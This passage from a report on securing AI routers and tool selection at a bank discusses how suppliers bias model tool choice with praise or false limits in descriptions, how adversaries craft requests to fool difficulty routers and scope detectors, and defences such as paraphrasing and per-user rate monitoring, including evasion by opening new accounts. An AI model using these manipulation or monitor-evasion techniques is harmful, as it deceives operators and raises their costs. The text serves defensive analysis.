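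A system-prompt warning that some tools came from commercial partners was less effective. In the exploratory test, it had a clear effect on only one of five models. Developers are also unlikely to stop adding praise voluntarily, because each one gains from it whatever the others do.

A supplier could still enter a false limit in a structured field as easily as write a false sentence, and Wang did not test any way of checking these fields. A bank could run each outside tool on sample tasks before connecting it, then require a new review whenever the supplier changes the tool's name or description.

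#### Rewording requests

An operator can also have a language model paraphrase each request before the router reads it, which would probably remove unnatural additions. Shafran and colleagues consider this impractical because the extra model call could cancel the savings that justify a difficulty router. This objection is weaker for a bank, whose router mainly finds the right specialist. But paraphrasing can drop a detail such as "on the first of every month", so the specialist should still receive the original message.

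#### Rate monitoring

Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose requests go to the expensive model unusually often, and possibly giving each user a separate threshold. The operator of a scope detector could look for similar patterns, such as one customer sending many slight variations of a rejected request, or a sudden rise in requests that score just above the threshold.

Some unusual users will be innocent. A customer with complicated finances may ask many hard questions, and one who gets a bad answer may reword the question several times. The method also needs a history for each user, so an adversary can avoid it by opening a new account every few requests. This is easier on a free public chatbot than at a bank that verifies its customers' identities.

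Monitoring works best against attacks that need many requests, such as running up a bill. It is much weaker against an adversary who prepares the attack on another router and needs only one request to succeed.
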